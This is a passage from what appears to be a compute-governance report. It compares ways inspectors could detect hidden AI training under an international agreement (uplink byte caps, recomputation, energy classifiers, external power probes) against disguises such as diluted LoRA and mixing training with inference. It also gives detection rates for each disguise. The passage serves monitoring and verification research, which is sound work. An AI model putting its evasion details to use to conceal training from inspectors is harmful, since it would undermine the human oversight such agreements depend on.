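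With several training pods, the traffic would be easier to notice. Miahi and Belilovsky cut each exchange for the 7-billion-weight model from 30.5 GB to 1.77 GB. In their example, with 50 seconds of computation between exchanges, that averages 35 MB/s. This would fit under Lucid's cap but is many times the 1 to 2 MB/s that Lucid expects a text pod to send.

Cursor's method would also leave a trace in the traffic. To keep training stable, the generating machines reported which experts had handled each token in every layer that uses experts. In a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 58 such layers and eight chosen experts in each, that is 464 numbers per token. At 1 byte per number, a rack generating 100,000 tokens per second would send 46 MB/s of these reports. Other RL systems may not need them, so their absence would be only weak evidence against RL training.

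Lucid wants to cover these gaps in a second phase by recomputation, where the inspector reruns some of the declared work and checks that the results match. This could detect RL if the operator had to commit to one fixed set of weights. The generating pods would be doing real inference, but their weights would differ slightly from the declared ones after every training step. The inspector's comparison would have to be precise enough to detect changes that small.

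### How developers divide their computing power

Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether RL that evades the limits could make models much more capable. Cursor's results suggest that it could. The company started from Kimi K2.5, an openly available model, and scored both that model and the resulting one with its own testing software.

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CursorBench, Cursor's own test of programming tasks | 36.0 | 61.3 |
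| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.7 |

Composer 2 scored between two leading models of the time on CursorBench, Claude Opus 4.6 at 58.2 and GPT-5.4 at 63.9. RL does not explain the whole gain, because Cursor first continued pretraining the model on a large amount of code. Kimi's developers report a score of 73.0 on SWE-bench Multilingual, which would mean Composer 2 barely improved on Kimi on that benchmark.

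According to the vendor blog Digital Applied, Cursor has said that post-training (all training after pretraining) for its earlier model, Composer 1.5, used more computing power than pretraining the base model. The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5 series all used the same base model, GPT-4o, and that post-training drove OpenAI's gains for 18 months. It adds that OpenAI has since solved its pretraining problems. Epoch AI believes that for GPT-5, OpenAI scaled up post-training on a smaller model instead of adapting one the size of GPT-4.5.

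The best division of computing power between pretraining and RL is less certain. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share for RL rose from about 20% to 28% as models grew from 50 million to 680 million weights. Those models are about a thousand times smaller than the ones an agreement would cover. Epoch AI warns that there is little public data on scaling RL.

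Final training runs account for only a small part of developers' research spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the cost of the runs that produced released models with each company's total spending on research and development computing.

| Company | Period of spending | Research and development computing | Share for final training runs |
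|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. These shares are rough. One video model makes up about 40% of MiniMax's total for final runs, and Denain and Wu could estimate its cost only within a wide range. Spending also overstates the computation used in experiments, because chips sit idle more often during research. The OpenAI figure may be out of date, since Epoch AI estimates the company's 2026 computing budget at about $50 billion, roughly triple that of 2025.

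Denain and Wu do not say how many experiments would fit in one pod, but small ones would, and an operator could run hundreds of them on separate pods that never communicate. Developers use these experiments to learn what works at larger scale. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns this from others could reproduce a frontier model for a fraction of the original cost. A state that kept experimenting during a ban could therefore be ready to train a large model quickly if the agreement ended.

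Many chips could become available for such work. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and training and $2.7 billion on inference. If an agreement allowed such a company to run only inference, about 60% of its computing would need a new declared use.

### Measuring energy instead of bytes

An inspector could look for training inside a pod by measuring the chips instead of their messages. Rahman and Tajdari built a classifier of chip readings that was 98% accurate on about 1,400 runs of training, inference and other work. It wrongly flagged about 3% of the recordings without training, so an inspector watching thousands of chips would need a second check.

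Training uses about three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens. Both run text forwards through the model, but training also runs a backward pass to compute the gradient, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. An operator can move this energy use to another time or reduce it by training less, but can't otherwise avoid it.

Rahman and Tajdari tested the classifier in five rounds, each time designing new disguises and then retraining the classifier on them. After the third round they added features based on cumulative energy and on how power and memory use vary together. The table shows how often the classifier detected disguised training, first when it had seen no disguises and then when it had seen others but not the one being tested.

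| Round | Class of disguise | Trained on no disguises | Trained on other disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how busy the chip looks | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory or imitating other work | 0–91% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Mixing training with inference | 52–60% | 87–100% |
| 4 | Combinations, on one chip | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| 4 | Spreading the work over several chips | 72–100% | At least 99.6% |
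| 5 | Designed with knowledge of the classifier | Not tested | 43–87% |

Once the classifier had trained on examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time. Without examples, it did worst on diluted LoRA, which scatters small LoRA updates among a lot of inference, and caught it only 43% of the time.

The good multi-chip results are the most relevant to large models, but the tests used at most eight GPUs in one server. The classifier also relied partly on traffic between chips, which a byte counter on the uplink would not measure. Neither this study nor the power-probe study described below included RL. In RL, a pod that only generates attempts runs ordinary inference, so a classifier would correctly label it as such. Only the pods that update the weights would look like training.

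Energy use, like byte counts, needs a baseline. A chip that serves three times as many tokens uses about as much energy as one that trains, so an energy total is suspicious only if it is too high for the amount of work the operator declares. A byte counter could give a rough estimate of how much text a pod handled, but an operator could inflate that figure with dummy answers unless the inspector checked that the answers were genuine.

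### A power probe outside the chip

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 chip, because an operator could fake the chip's own readings. They recorded 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work for five seconds at a time, taking 10 million readings per second. Their classifier was 97% accurate on models it had not been trained on.

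The clearest sign of training was the weight update. Memory speed limits this step, so the chip draws less power than it does while computing gradients, and the probe records a brief dip.

Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four disguises. The classifier caught each one at least 99% of the time after training on the other three, except diluted LoRA, which it caught 48 to 88% of the time. In that disguise, the update took up only about 1% of the recording, so features averaged over five seconds barely changed. They added a rule that detects the power dip, and detection rose to at least 98%. The rule raised some additional false alarms on recordings that were not used to set its threshold.

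These results come from favorable conditions. Every recording of ordinary training contained at least one complete weight update, but a large model can take 10 to 20 seconds per training step, so most five-second recordings of one would miss the update. The inference recordings covered only reading text, not writing answers. An inspector would also need physical access to the power supply of every chip and a way to prevent tampering with the probes.

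### What dilution costs

The four disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69% compared with ordinary fine-tuning, so a run would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. Diluted LoRA was slower because of the inference mixed in to hide the updates, since LoRA alone is faster than full fine-tuning. The interconnect prototype's limit would slow training much more, by a factor of 67 for a DeepSeek-sized run with compressed updates.

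Rahman and Tajdari argue that dilution would be too expensive at frontier scale, but the byte counter already makes many of those runs difficult. The runs it misses are smaller, and their operators can afford to dilute them. At Lucid's speed, a run the size of Covenant-72B would take 19 days on one rack, or about six months if the operator used a tenth of the rack's time for training and served customers with the rest.

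Over those six months, the rack would serve about 10% fewer tokens than an honest one while using a similar amount of energy. An inspector who added up both could in principle notice the difference, even if each update was brief. But energy per token also depends on prompt length and on how many requests the rack handles at once, and ordinary changes in demand could easily shift it by more than 10%. The inspector would need to know what work the rack had done, which requires the kind of access that byte counting was meant to avoid.
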